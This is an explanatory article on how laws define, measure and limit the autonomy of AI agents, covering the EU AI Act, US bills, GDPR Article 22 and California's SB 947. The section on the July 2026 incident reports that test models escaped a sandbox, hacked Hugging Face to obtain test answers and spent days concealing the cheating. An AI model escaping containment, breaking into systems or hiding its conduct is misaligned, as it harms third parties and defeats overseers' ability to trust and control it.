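# Legal limits on the autonomy of AI systems placed on the market

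## What a limit on AI autonomy is and why legislators are considering one

A legal limit on AI autonomy is a binding rule about what an AI system may decide or do without a person, or under what conditions it may do so. Autonomy is the extent to which a system chooses and carries out actions without a person deciding or approving each one. The subject has become more urgent as AI agents have spread. These systems pursue a goal over several steps and use tools such as browsers, code or payment accounts. The European Union has had a general AI law since 2024, and by October 2026 members of the US Congress had introduced or announced at least five bills relevant to agents.

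A consumer might subscribe to an AI agent that arranges trips. It can read her email, compare flights, book hotels and pay with a stored card. When she asks it to get her to a conference in Lisbon for under €600, it chooses an itinerary and books it. A legislator could restrict this agent at several points. The law might make the choice of itinerary a reserved decision, one that a person must make regardless of what the system can do. Or the law might let the agent choose but allow it to pay only with her approval or under a standing authority, which is permission given in advance for a class of actions, such as buying rail tickets under €100. The law might instead require human oversight, the arrangements by which a person can understand, monitor, override or interrupt a system in use. It might require the company to maintain a shutdown capability, the technical ability to slow, suspend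 or stop the agent. Or it might keep the agent off the market, either permanently or until the agent passes a check.

Some of these rules burden the traveller much more than others. If the traveller must approve every payment, much of the reason for having the agent is gone. A stop button is almost no burden on a normal day, but it does little to help once the agent has bought a non-refundable ticket.

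### Autonomy, capability and risk

Capability is how well a system can do a task, and risk is how likely and how bad the harm from a given use would be. Neither determines how autonomous the system is. A translation program may translate better than most professionals but do nothing until someone pastes in a text. The travel agent becomes more autonomous when its owner switches off the confirmation prompt, even though its model has not changed.

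*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment that shows an AI system can have wide autonomy even when its capability is uneven and the stakes are trivial. The AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine, choosing the stock and setting the prices. Claude sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and at one point proposed to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. A later version with better tools did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters it then lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The stakes would be much higher if a system had the same autonomy over a hospital's purchasing.

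Legislators often address autonomy indirectly, through risk or capability. The EU sorts systems mainly by use, as a proxy for risk. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill on shutdown capability, uses computing power as a proxy for capability, initially covering systems that took more than $100 million worth of it to develop. An agent built cheaply on a small model would fall outside that threshold no matter how much autonomy its owner gave it. Common Dreams' *Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do* (2026), an opinion piece, argues for limits on what agents have authority to do. Senator Mark Warner's pending AI AGENT Act comes close to that. It would require consumer agents to work under documented, revocable authorisation of limited scope, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of legal scholarship.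 Researchers have also proposed scales that grade autonomy directly.

### Which rules bind, and whom

Binding law is law that a court or authority can enforce through fines, orders or damages. Official guidance is a public body's interpretation of the law or its recommendations. For example, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners have urged organisations to give agents only the access they need, log the agents' actions and keep people overseeing them. The law firm Baker McKenzie takes such guidance as a sign of what regulators will come to expect, but ignoring it does not in itself break the law. Voluntary codes are rules that private bodies write for themselves. A company code sets out how a developer's own models should behave, and a professional code binds the members of a professional body.

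Voluntary rules and binding law can overlap. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models (models that can do many kinds of task and that companies can build into many different systems) is voluntary, but it explains how to comply with binding duties. European law also gives weight to harmonised standards, which are technical standards with a reference in the EU's Official Journal. A product that follows one has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities accept that it meets the matching legal requirement unless someone shows otherwise. In the United States, the proposed Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write security standards for agents. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push federal contractors bidding for new work to meet them, according to *Lawmakers unveil new bill to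 secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026).

A rule also has to specify who must comply with it. One company may have trained the model behind the travel agent, while another built the travel product and sells it under its own name. Both are providers, the first of a model and the second of a system. An employer that rolls the product out to its staff is a deployer, which uses the system under its own authority in the course of its activities. The employee who types in the destination is a user. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the gaps in information between these parties. For example, the model's developer may not know which accounts the product can reach, and the employer cannot inspect the model. When a private traveller subscribes for herself, there may be no deployer, because the EU definition excludes personal, non-professional use. Any limit on a consumer agent therefore has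 to apply mostly to the provider.

### The EU AI Act in outline

The AI Act applies to providers that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever those providers are based. Placing on the market means first making a product available there; for an agent, that usually means offering it as an online service. The Act sorts systems by intended use, as Gardhouse and colleagues set out. It prohibits some practices, including harmful manipulation. It treats a system as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, under listed EU safety legislation, or if its provider intends it for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. High-risk systems need a conformity assessment, in which the provider or an outside body checks before sale that the system meets the legal requirements. Articles 14 and 26 also set duties of human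 oversight for these systems. Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which are heavier for models that pose systemic risk. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new start dates for the high-risk duties as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. The European Commission said this sequence was meant to have technical standards ready before the duties begin.

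The AI Act has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Act's existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are broad enough to cover them, and a model's level of autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in designating it as a systemic risk. The travel agent's provider has few duties under the Act. It must observe the prohibitions and, since 2 August 2026, the transparency rules for systems that interact with people. Most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems, and booking flights is not a high-risk use. An agent that screens job applicants would be high-risk, but those duties would not apply to it before December 2027.

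### The July 2026 incident

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed a break-in to part of its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the whole operation to an autonomous AI agent system. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype, had carried out the break-in. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability in an environment without direct internet access. The models found a way out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

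*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reported later testimony from Chris Painter, president of the nonprofit evaluator METR. He said that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, that some 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face, and that the agents spent days trying to conceal their cheating. Hugging Face found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models.

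All this happened in OpenAI's own testing, not in a customer's use of a product. OpenAI had already released one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, but for the test it deliberately reduced both models' refusals and left off the filters it uses in production. It never intended to release the other model, a prototype. A rule covering only systems in the form customers receive would not have governed the test. The episode is good evidence of what current models can do in pursuit of a narrow goal when safeguards are off, but weaker evidence of how often a consumer agent with its safeguards on oversteps its instructions. Nobody seems to know how often that happens, and Senator Andy Kim raised the concern at the hearing that companies may never report many agent incidents.

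Legislators have still cited the break-in. The press release for the AI Kill Switch Act, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026), names it as proof that the danger is no longer theoretical. But as Virtualization Review (2026) pointed out, the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, so the incident did not prompt it. The bill's text does not mention the break-in, and it excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing" from the incidents it covers. It is therefore unclear whether the bill would apply, because the models were being tested but the company they broke into was not part of the test.

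Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar also cited the incident when they announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI (Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Other bills are connected to it by timing and subject. The sponsors of the Stop Rogue AI Act introduced it amid concern about the breach. Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy had proposed criminal and civil liability for the developers and operators of agents that hack. The report came a day after Hawley chaired the Senate hearing on rogue agents.

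### The case for limits

A faulty AI travel agent can misread a fare for thousands of subscribers in an afternoon, before anyone at the company has looked at a log, whereas a traveller who makes the same mistake loses only one fare. The Regulatory Review describes agents as operating at a speed and scale that outpace conventional oversight. In the vending machine case, Claude's failures were also spread along a chain of actions, many of which would have looked harmless to a person checking them one at a time.

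An agent's speed matters most when its actions cannot be undone. A hotel may refund a mistaken booking, but a bank may be unable to recover a transfer, and no one can recall a confidential email once its recipient has read it. This is the best reason to require approval before an act instead of a remedy after it. It is also a reason to require approval selectively, since many of an agent's actions are easy to reverse.

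It can also be unclear who is responsible for the harm. The traveller set a goal but never chose the flight. The travel company can blame the model, and the model's developer can blame the company that connected it to a credit card. Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, traditionally looks for a link between human intent and a harmful outcome, and consumer law relies on a buyer who reads the disclosures. Both are harder to apply when an agent makes the choice. A developer can also set up a shopping agent to favour retailers that share revenue with it, through instructions the user never sees. The legal scholar Christina Lee calls developers with this kind of hidden influence "shadow principals" and argues that agency law, the law on acting for someone else, does not account for them.

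At the Senate hearing, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, raised a parallel problem in criminal law, where many offences require proof of a person's intent. He urged lawmakers to consider strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, when agents cause death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure. This would impose liability for the harm without forbidding any particular act, so it is as much an alternative to an autonomy limit as an argument for one.

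### The case against special rules

Agents are useful because they act without asking. Gardhouse and colleagues, who want tighter governance, accept that agents could bring substantial productivity gains. Every compulsory approval reduces those gains. In Washington, concern about lost benefits tends to be expressed as concern about China. Senator Joni Ernst told the hearing that China would not pause if the United States did. Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that the Chinese government, which is so strict with the internet, would let rogue agents operate unchecked in its economy. Their exchange is much more relevant to slowing the development of advanced models than to whether a travel app must ask before it pays.

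A second objection is that the law already deals with agents. Baker McKenzie points to the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, under which a contract made through an "electronic agent" can bind the person behind it, and to a California statute that bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. In an early case, a court ordered a company to keep its browser agent out of a marketplace's password-protected pages, even though customers had given the agent access to their accounts, but the order is on hold pending appeal. Maarten Herbosch of KU Leuven argues that tort law needs targeted refinements rather than an overhaul, because courts already handle similar causation problems in medical malpractice cases.

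This argument is strongest for harms that money can repair. Most of the law it relies on applies after the damage is done, and against a defendant the victim can identify. Courts can sometimes act in advance. In September 2026 an advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, seeking an order to bar OpenAI's agents from accessing third-party systems without permission. If the group wins, the order would effectively limit AI autonomy without a new statute, though it would bind only OpenAI. OpenAI calls the suit meritless. Ohm thinks existing law may well apply to the Hugging Face break-in but still prefers legislation, because the alternative is years of "confusing case law".

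The last objection is that a statute based on today's description of an agent might not cover next year's products. European legislators settled the AI Act before agents came into wide use, and the European Commission concedes that people use the term "AI agent" inconsistently and that its own view of agents is preliminary. Drafters can address this by providing for regular updates. The AI Kill Switch Act would have the Secretary of Homeland Security update by rule, every year, which companies and systems it covers. Drafters can also define an agent by what it does. The E-SIGN Act defines an electronic agent as one that acts in whole or in part "without review or action by an individual", and twenty-six years later that definition still covers an AI agent that books a flight, without having needed an update.

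## How a law can define and measure autonomy

Under the E-SIGN Act, software either is an electronic agent or is not, which is enough to settle whether a contract binds the person behind the software. A law that imposes stricter duties on more autonomous systems must define degrees of autonomy and state the degree at which a duty begins. A provider should be able to determine before launch whether its product reaches that degree, and an authority should be able to check the answer. The classification should also change when the danger changes, but not merely because someone adds a dialogue box.

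### Levels based on what the user does

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's developer designs it to operate without user involvement. It grades autonomy by the role left to the user, and illustrates each level with the same request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

At level 1 the user is an operator. She plans the work and does most of it, while the agent suggests search queries or summarises a document she has opened. At level 2 she is a collaborator. She and the agent divide the tasks, and she can take over the agent's share at any time. At level 3 she is a consultant. The agent leads and asks for her preferences and direction. She can pause it and request changes but may be unable to take over. At level 4 she is an approver. The agent contacts her only when it encounters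 something it cannot resolve alone, such as a missing password or a consequential action that needs her approval. At level 5 she is an observer who can read a log and use an emergency off-switch.

The model, the tools and the computer are the same at all five levels. This is the most useful part of the scheme for a legislator, because a provider can comply with a limit by changing the design, without shipping a weaker model.

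The scale has gaps as a legal trigger. Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another AI agent, so a shopping agent would sit at level 4 if a second agent approved its purchases, with no person involved. A statute would need to specify a human being, as the E-SIGN Act does with the word "individual". Level 4 also depends on the agent recognising which actions are consequential, which Feng and colleagues list as an open problem, along with users who approve everything without reading it. Agents at different levels can also pose much the same risk. In their example, one agent earns money entirely by itself, while another has a lower level because it fails alone but succeeds once a user clicks "approve".

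Several other scales exist. *Defining AI Agents*, a survey by Lassiter and Bent (2026), describes one by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, adapted from the levels of driving automation, that grades an agent by how much of the work it can perform without oversight. Another, by Morris and colleagues, runs from AI as a tool to AI as an agent, and its higher levels become available as capability grows. Both are hard to use for a limit on autonomy because a more capable model can move up the scale while its permissions stay the same.

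The OECD, an intergovernmental body, distinguishes four levels of autonomy by how an action comes about. At the first, the system only recommends. At the second, it proposes an action and waits for approval. At the third, it acts unless a person stops it. At the fourth, it acts with no human involvement. A drafter could apply these levels to each action separately, which makes them easier to write into a statute. The travel agent could be at the fourth level for searching and the second for paying. The third level needs care, because a right to stop a purchase is of little use if the purchase goes through within a second.

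### Separating autonomy from reach and from capability

An agent that can use only a calculator might run all day in the background without supervision. It would be highly autonomous under the definition above, but close to harmless. Feng and colleagues handle such cases by distinguishing autonomy from what they call agency, the capacity to carry out intentional actions, which depends on the agent's tools.

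Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, turn that second property into a scale of its own. They keep the five user roles and add five levels of reach:

1. The system works only with text that someone gives it.
2. It can use safe local tools, such as a checker for missing fields in a form.
3. It can read outside sources but cannot change them.
4. It can make changes that are cheap to undo, such as drafts and pending records.
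5. It can make changes that are costly to undo, such as final submissions and payments.

On their account, whether an action can be undone depends on the action, not on who authorised it. For example, a non-refundable ticket is still non-refundable if the traveller approved the purchase.

Safin and Balta argue that an AI system's reach should shrink as its autonomy grows, because a person has fewer chances to catch a mistake. An agent that continuously scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal dashboard is acceptable even under strict rules, since it cannot alter any official record. An agent that files contracts from start to finish without human approval is the hardest to justify. They draw this trade-off as curves but assume no formal relationship behind them, so a legislator cannot use the chart to set a threshold.

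*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a second proposal, an internal framework for ExxonMobil in which reviewers give each agent two grades. The capability grade (C1 to C5) records what the agent can technically do, and the allowed autonomy grade (A1 to A5) records what the company permits. At A1 a person calls the agent for each task, and at A2 the agent only advises. At A3 it acts under supervision, and its actions must be approved, reversible or otherwise safeguarded. At A4 people set the goal and the constraints but do not approve individual steps, and at A5 they set only policies.

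Reviewers first assess an agent's capability, which limits the level they can permit. A C3 agent, for example, can go no higher than A3. They then ask whether the risk is acceptable at that level. If not, they move down a level and ask again. If the risk is still unacceptable at A1, the company should redesign the application. Reversibility also matters a great deal. Zheng and colleagues count a coding agent's changes to a source-control repository as reversible, but not an agent's commands to an industrial chemical process.

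Employers already require permission for tasks their staff are able to do. A junior engineer may know how to restart a plant and still need a signature. A legislature could similarly cap the autonomy it permits for a class of uses, however capable the models become, and Feng and colleagues propose certificates that would record such a cap. But the central step in the ExxonMobil procedure is the question "Is the risk acceptable?", which the company answers with its own questionnaires. A statute would have to define acceptable risk or specify who decides.

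### One travel agent, classified twice

Suppose the travel agent asks its owner to confirm each payment. It also asks her for information only she has, such as a passport number. She then switches off payment confirmation for trips under €600 and changes nothing else.

| Scheme | With payment confirmation | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Level 4 (approver) | Level 4 (approver) |
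| Safin and Balta | Autonomy 4, reach 5 | Autonomy 5 for payments, reach 5 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Capability C4, allowed autonomy A3 | Capability C4, allowed autonomy A4 |

On a strict reading, the single scale does not reflect the change, because level 5 is for agents that neither need nor permit any involvement, and this agent still asks for the passport number. A provider could keep almost any product out of level 5 by leaving in one question.

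The change does affect the agent's rating under the other two schemes. Under Safin and Balta's scheme, removing a checkpoint moves the agent towards the observer level at that step, but its reach stays the same because it could already pay. If she had kept the confirmation and let the agent only hold fares, its reach would have dropped to 4 and its autonomy would not have changed. Under the ExxonMobil framework, the agent moves from supervised action to pursuing a goal within fixed constraints, which requires considerably stronger justification. An agent with capability C3 could not have been given the new permission.

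A bill that imposed duties on agents "at level 4 or above" would cover both versions of the product, or only the second, depending on which scale it used. Drafters who borrow a scale need to copy its definitions into the statute along with its numbers.

### The objection that autonomy has no levels

Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, think it is a mistake to place AI systems on a scale of autonomy. They examined eleven regulatory and industry frameworks and found what they call a "levels of autonomy" fallacy in several, including the AI Act. An ordinary chatbot produces text and stops. To build an agent, a developer puts the model in a loop. The model produces text, and a program interprets it as an instruction to a tool, runs it, and returns the result to the model, repeating until a stopping condition is met. Osmond and Jego regard this as a difference in kind, but a scale from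 "fully manual" to "fully autonomous" distinguishes a chatbot from an agent only by the degree of human presence.

They therefore argue that regulators focus on the wrong things. A small, old model with write access to a live database can do damage that a far more advanced model producing only text cannot. They want rules to target what developers set: the system prompt (the standing instructions), tool permissions, the agent's isolation from other systems, and the code that runs the loop. They also warn that a law reserving the term "agentic" for the top levels would create a safe harbour for simpler agents just below, which already act through tools.

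They are right that the break matters. Zheng and colleagues find the same break in their framework, where failures below A3 are bad advice and failures from A3 up are unwanted actions. But a test for a loop and tools is only pass or fail, and nearly every product that an autonomy limit is meant for passes. For example, the travel agent passes with or without the payment confirmation.

The best reply is in Osmond and Jego's own account, which describes autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step between the model's output and the execution of a tool call. A developer can require confirmation for some calls and not others, so two agents built on an identical loop can differ in how autonomous they are. A law can therefore have both a threshold and a scale. The threshold would be whether the system carries out actions through tools, and above it the duties would grow with the kinds of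 action the system takes without confirmation. Safin and Balta's grid can accommodate both, since a system that only produces text sits at the bottom of the reach scale however it handles approvals.

Their claim that the prompt, the permissions and the surrounding code strictly bound what an agent can do also needs some qualification. In the July 2026 break-in, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. A list of permissions records what a developer meant an agent to reach, but what the agent can reach depends on how well the developer enforces the list.

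### Autonomy in the EU AI Act

The AI Act's first definition describes an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as recommendations or decisions. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, read the phrase as covering the full range, from an agent that needs confirmation for every action to one that needs none. The phrase therefore does little to distinguish one AI system from another. Nannini and colleagues see the lack of a legal definition of "agent" as deliberate, because a definition tied to current designs would have needed constant updating.

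Autonomy matters more when the European Commission considers adding a use to the high-risk list. One factor under Article 7 is how autonomously the system acts and whether a person can override it. The Commission reviews the list every year and published its first review on 22 May 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. It can add a use by delegated act, without a new law, but only within the eight areas already listed. Travel booking is in none of them, so the Commission could not add booking agents this way even if it had strong evidence that they were dangerous.

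Autonomy counts towards a general-purpose model's designation as a systemic risk and affects the duties that follow. According to the European Commission, the provider's risk management has to consider the model's autonomous capabilities and its use in agents. For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The Act provides no unit or method for measuring that level. Nannini and colleagues report that the draft European standard on risk management would require providers to take autonomy into account. However, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

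A system's autonomy does not determine whether it is high-risk. For the eight listed areas, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, state plainly that only the intended purpose counts and that human involvement cannot change it. An agent that ranks job applicants is a high-risk system even if a recruiter approves every ranking. Human involvement can help a provider only indirectly. The Act exempts some systems that perform narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, or that improve work a person has already finished, and the way people use a system can be evidence that its task is of that kind. Systems that profile people cannot be exempted, and a provider cannot obtain the exemption simply by requiring a human to be involved.

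Under the draft, the European Commission would also treat several agents working together towards a high-risk purpose as one system, so a provider could not avoid the high-risk rules by splitting a decision into parts that look harmless. A system marketed as useful for almost anything would also be high-risk if its provider did not consistently exclude high-risk uses, especially where those uses are feasible and foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising contradicted it. An agent sold only for booking travel therefore has few duties, but the same software could have the full set if it were sold as an assistant for every part of life, including recruitment.

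This approach blocks the easiest way to avoid regulation, which is to have an employee approve the system's decisions without scrutiny. But a provider that builds in careful human approval gets the same classification as one that does not, so the high-risk category gives companies no reason to choose a less autonomous design.

The guidance was still a draft as of October 2026. The Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and said it would adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the software vendor Secure Privacy. The final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities will use it as their starting point.

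### Substitutes for autonomy

Because autonomy is hard to measure, legislators often use a measure that is easier to count, most commonly computing power. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has the capabilities that make it a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and the AI Kill Switch Act sets its threshold in dollars spent on computing. A company knows this figure before release and keeps records that an authority can inspect. Computing thresholds identify the most capable models reasonably well, but they miss Osmond and Jego's small model with access to a live database. They also encourage companies to stop training just below the threshold, to build on someone else's model, or to spend the money on running the model longer instead of training it. A dollar threshold has a further problem, because the same money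 buys more capability every year.

Revenue is even easier to check, since accountants already audit it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting their affiliates. This threshold sensibly spares small firms paperwork, and revenue may loosely track how many people a product affects, but it has nothing to do with what the product does. Ten people can rent a model and release an agent that moves money, and a large developer can license its model to a small company that sells the product under its own name.

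Tool access comes much closer because it captures the step from answering to acting, but it is hard to count. Safin and Balta point out that an extra tool increases an agent's reach only if it expands what the agent can accomplish in the task at hand, so ten redundant search tools add nothing. A single tool that runs code, or a web browser, can replace dozens of specialised ones. A rule that counted tools would push developers to bundle them, or to hand the risky step to a second agent that has the tool. The Commission's idea of assessing linked agents as one system would be a reasonable way to address the use of a second agent.

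Permissions, meaning which actions an agent may take without asking, come close to defining autonomy. An authority can look them up in a product's settings and compare them with its logs. Nannini and colleagues argue that a provider's first compliance task is an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. A permission-based rule could use that inventory. Such a rule can still miss harmful combinations of permissions. For example, an agent with ordinary permissions to read and send email can leak a mailbox. Customers also change permissions after the sale. A provider could game the rule with a consent screen at installation on which the user authorises everything at once, so that every later action is formally permitted.

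Task length can mean how long a skilled person would need to do a task, or how long an agent works without human review. METR uses the first to measure models' capability by the length of the tasks they can complete. The second matters because small errors can compound over many steps. But an agent can make a ruinous payment in a second, while one that can only use a calculator can run all night without doing much harm. A company could also satisfy a time limit by splitting a job into short pieces or inserting a pointless check-in every few minutes.

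For rules about products, the best trigger of the five looks like a system's permission to take actions that are hard to undo. It changes with the danger, as the payment confirmation did, and it applies equally to cheap and expensive models. Computing power makes more sense as a trigger for duties on model developers, who may not know what tools their customers will attach.

### Testing how much help an agent needs

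Providers will not always describe their products accurately, so an authority needs a way to check their descriptions. Ordinary benchmarks measure an agent's capability, by testing whether it finishes a task, rather than its autonomy. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which a user stands by to help and the tester measures how much user involvement the agent needs.

The tester first picks a pass mark, such as completing 90% of a set of bookings. In the first round the agent works alone, and if it reaches the mark, it is at level 5. If it falls short, the user may approve or reject its actions in the next round, as at level 4. If it fails again, the user may also give feedback and direction, as at level 3, and so on down the levels. The least user involvement the agent needs to reach the pass mark determines its level. A full run can take five rounds, so Feng and colleagues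 suggest starting at the level the tester expects and moving up or down from there.

An agent's autonomy level depends on the pass mark. An agent that completes 80% of bookings alone and 95% with approvals is at level 5 if the mark is 75% and at level 4 if it is 90%. A regulator would have to fix the mark in advance, and a lower mark would put more agents at the top level.

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as a design choice, but their test measures the least help an agent needs, which depends partly on its skill. A clumsy agent with unlimited permission to spend money could fail without help and so be rated at a low level of autonomy. This is a good reason to use the test only alongside a check of the agent's permissions. A provider could also make its agent ask for help it does not need during an inspection. Testers can reduce this risk by running the product at the most permissive settings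 a customer can select.

Usage data provides evidence from real customers. Lassiter and Bent describe two measures. The human intervention rate is the average number of interventions per task, and interventions per step is the total number of interventions divided by the total number of steps the agent took. An intervention can be an approval, a rollback or some other correction. Suppose the travel agent books 1,000 trips of 20 steps each and its customers approve one payment per trip. That is 1 intervention per trip and 0.05 per step. If the customers switch off the confirmation and then intervene on only 30 of 1,000 trips, once each, the measures fall to 0.03 per trip and 0.0015 per step.

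That fall reflects a change of settings, and the agent is no more reliable than before. A low rate can also mean either that the agent is good or that its customers have stopped paying attention, and these call for opposite responses from a regulator. It would help to count approvals separately from corrections and to check a sample of unattended trips for errors that nobody noticed. The provider holds all of this data, so the law would have to require it to keep the logs and hand them over. The data doesn't exist until customers are using the product, so it cannot decide an agent's class on the day it goes on sale, though it can justify moving the agent into a stricter class later.

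## Decisions that must stay with a person

Legislators can avoid most of the difficulty of grading autonomy if they list the decisions a person must make instead of classifying systems. Most existing rules only forbid a machine to make certain decisions alone, so their effect depends on how much a person must do for the machine not to count as acting alone.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The best-known rule of this kind is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling", if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about someone, such as their health or reliability. The EU's Court of Justice reads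 this right as a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody has objected.

The GDPR does not define "decision". Its preamble gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human involvement. The GDPR also does not define "solely", which causes most of the problems discussed below.

A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights or status, for example by ending a contract or refusing a state benefit. "Similarly significant" is vaguer, but it covers refusing someone a loan or a job. A dismissal clearly qualifies, while a travel agent's choice between flights almost certainly does not.

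There are three exceptions. An organisation may leave the decision to software if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

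Article 22 of the GDPR does not fully reserve decisions to people, since a bank can let software refuse a customer a loan if she has explicitly consented to automated decisions. Employers have less scope to rely on consent, because regulators doubt that workers can freely refuse it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed widening the contract exception, so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

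Nannini and colleagues list Article 22 of the GDPR, alongside the AI Act's high-risk duties, among the rules that apply to an agent that screens CVs and drafts rejection emails. A recruiter's genuine approval can take the rejection outside Article 22, but it does not change the agent's classification under the AI Act.

### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a German agency that scores how likely people are to pay their debts. A woman was refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied a score, and she asked the agency what data it held and how the scoring worked. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

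On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice rejected that argument. It held that calculating the score automatically is itself a decision under Article 22 when a third party "draws strongly" on the score to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was also concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then owe the applicant nothing under Article 22, and the bank could not explain the calculation because it had never seen it.

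Under the judgment, the weight given to the output matters more than whether a person takes the final step. A score that a loan officer nearly always follows is still an automated decision, even if the officer signs every refusal. The judgment also places duties on the company that produces the score, which would often be the provider under the AI Act.

However, the Court did not specify what counts as "strongly". The test is easy to apply to a bank that refuses 99% of low scorers, but harder to apply to one that refuses 60% after looking at their payslips. The agency's legal position depends on how heavily the bank relies on the score, which the agency may not know.

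### California's SB 947

California's rule is narrower and more detailed. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act of 2026", on 30 September 2026, after vetoing a different version the year before. The act takes effect on 1 July 2027. No other US state has such a ban, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the enacted text. The law covers software that issues a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human discretion and that materially affects people. It sets no minimum level of autonomy. An employer may not "rely solely" on such a system when disciplining or dismissing an employee. An employer that relies "primarily" on the system's output must direct a human to corroborate the decision. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate,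 incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

An employer that relied primarily on a system for a decision must also say so in writing when it tells the employee the decision. The notice must confirm that a human reviewed the decision and give her someone to contact. She can then ask for a description of the data about her that the system used.

The act defines neither "solely" nor "primarily". WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that CalChamber, the business group that led the opposition, complained of "overly broad definitions or undefined standards". The complaint is fair, but the act deals with some of the uncertainty through the burden of proof. Once someone shows that a system played a part in the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed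 the rules. This seems sensible, because the employer, not the dismissed worker, holds the logs.

The corroboration duty is weaker than it appears, because the reviewer may use the data that went into the system's output instead of personnel files, witness interviews or the employee's work. A California State Assembly committee analysis described the bill as requiring "independent corroboration", but the enacted text does not include the word "independent".

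Legislators weakened the bill in other ways too. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows the successive amendments. Earlier versions let workers sue for damages themselves and covered "deactivation", which is how a platform cuts off a driver or courier. The final version leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, and its main provisions no longer mention deactivation, though the word remains in the clause on the burden of proof, probably by oversight. The enacted ban on sole reliance does not cover hiring, pay or shifts, and a union contract can waive the whole act if it provides other protection from algorithmic management. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, whereas the maximum fine for breaching Article 22 of the GDPR is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

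### Scoring a questionnaire and interpreting the score

On the day he signed SB 947, Newsom vetoed SB 903, a bill on AI in psychotherapy. LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records the veto. The bill had passed its final votes 40–0 in the Senate and 74–1 in the Assembly, far above the two-thirds needed for an override, but overrides are rare in California.

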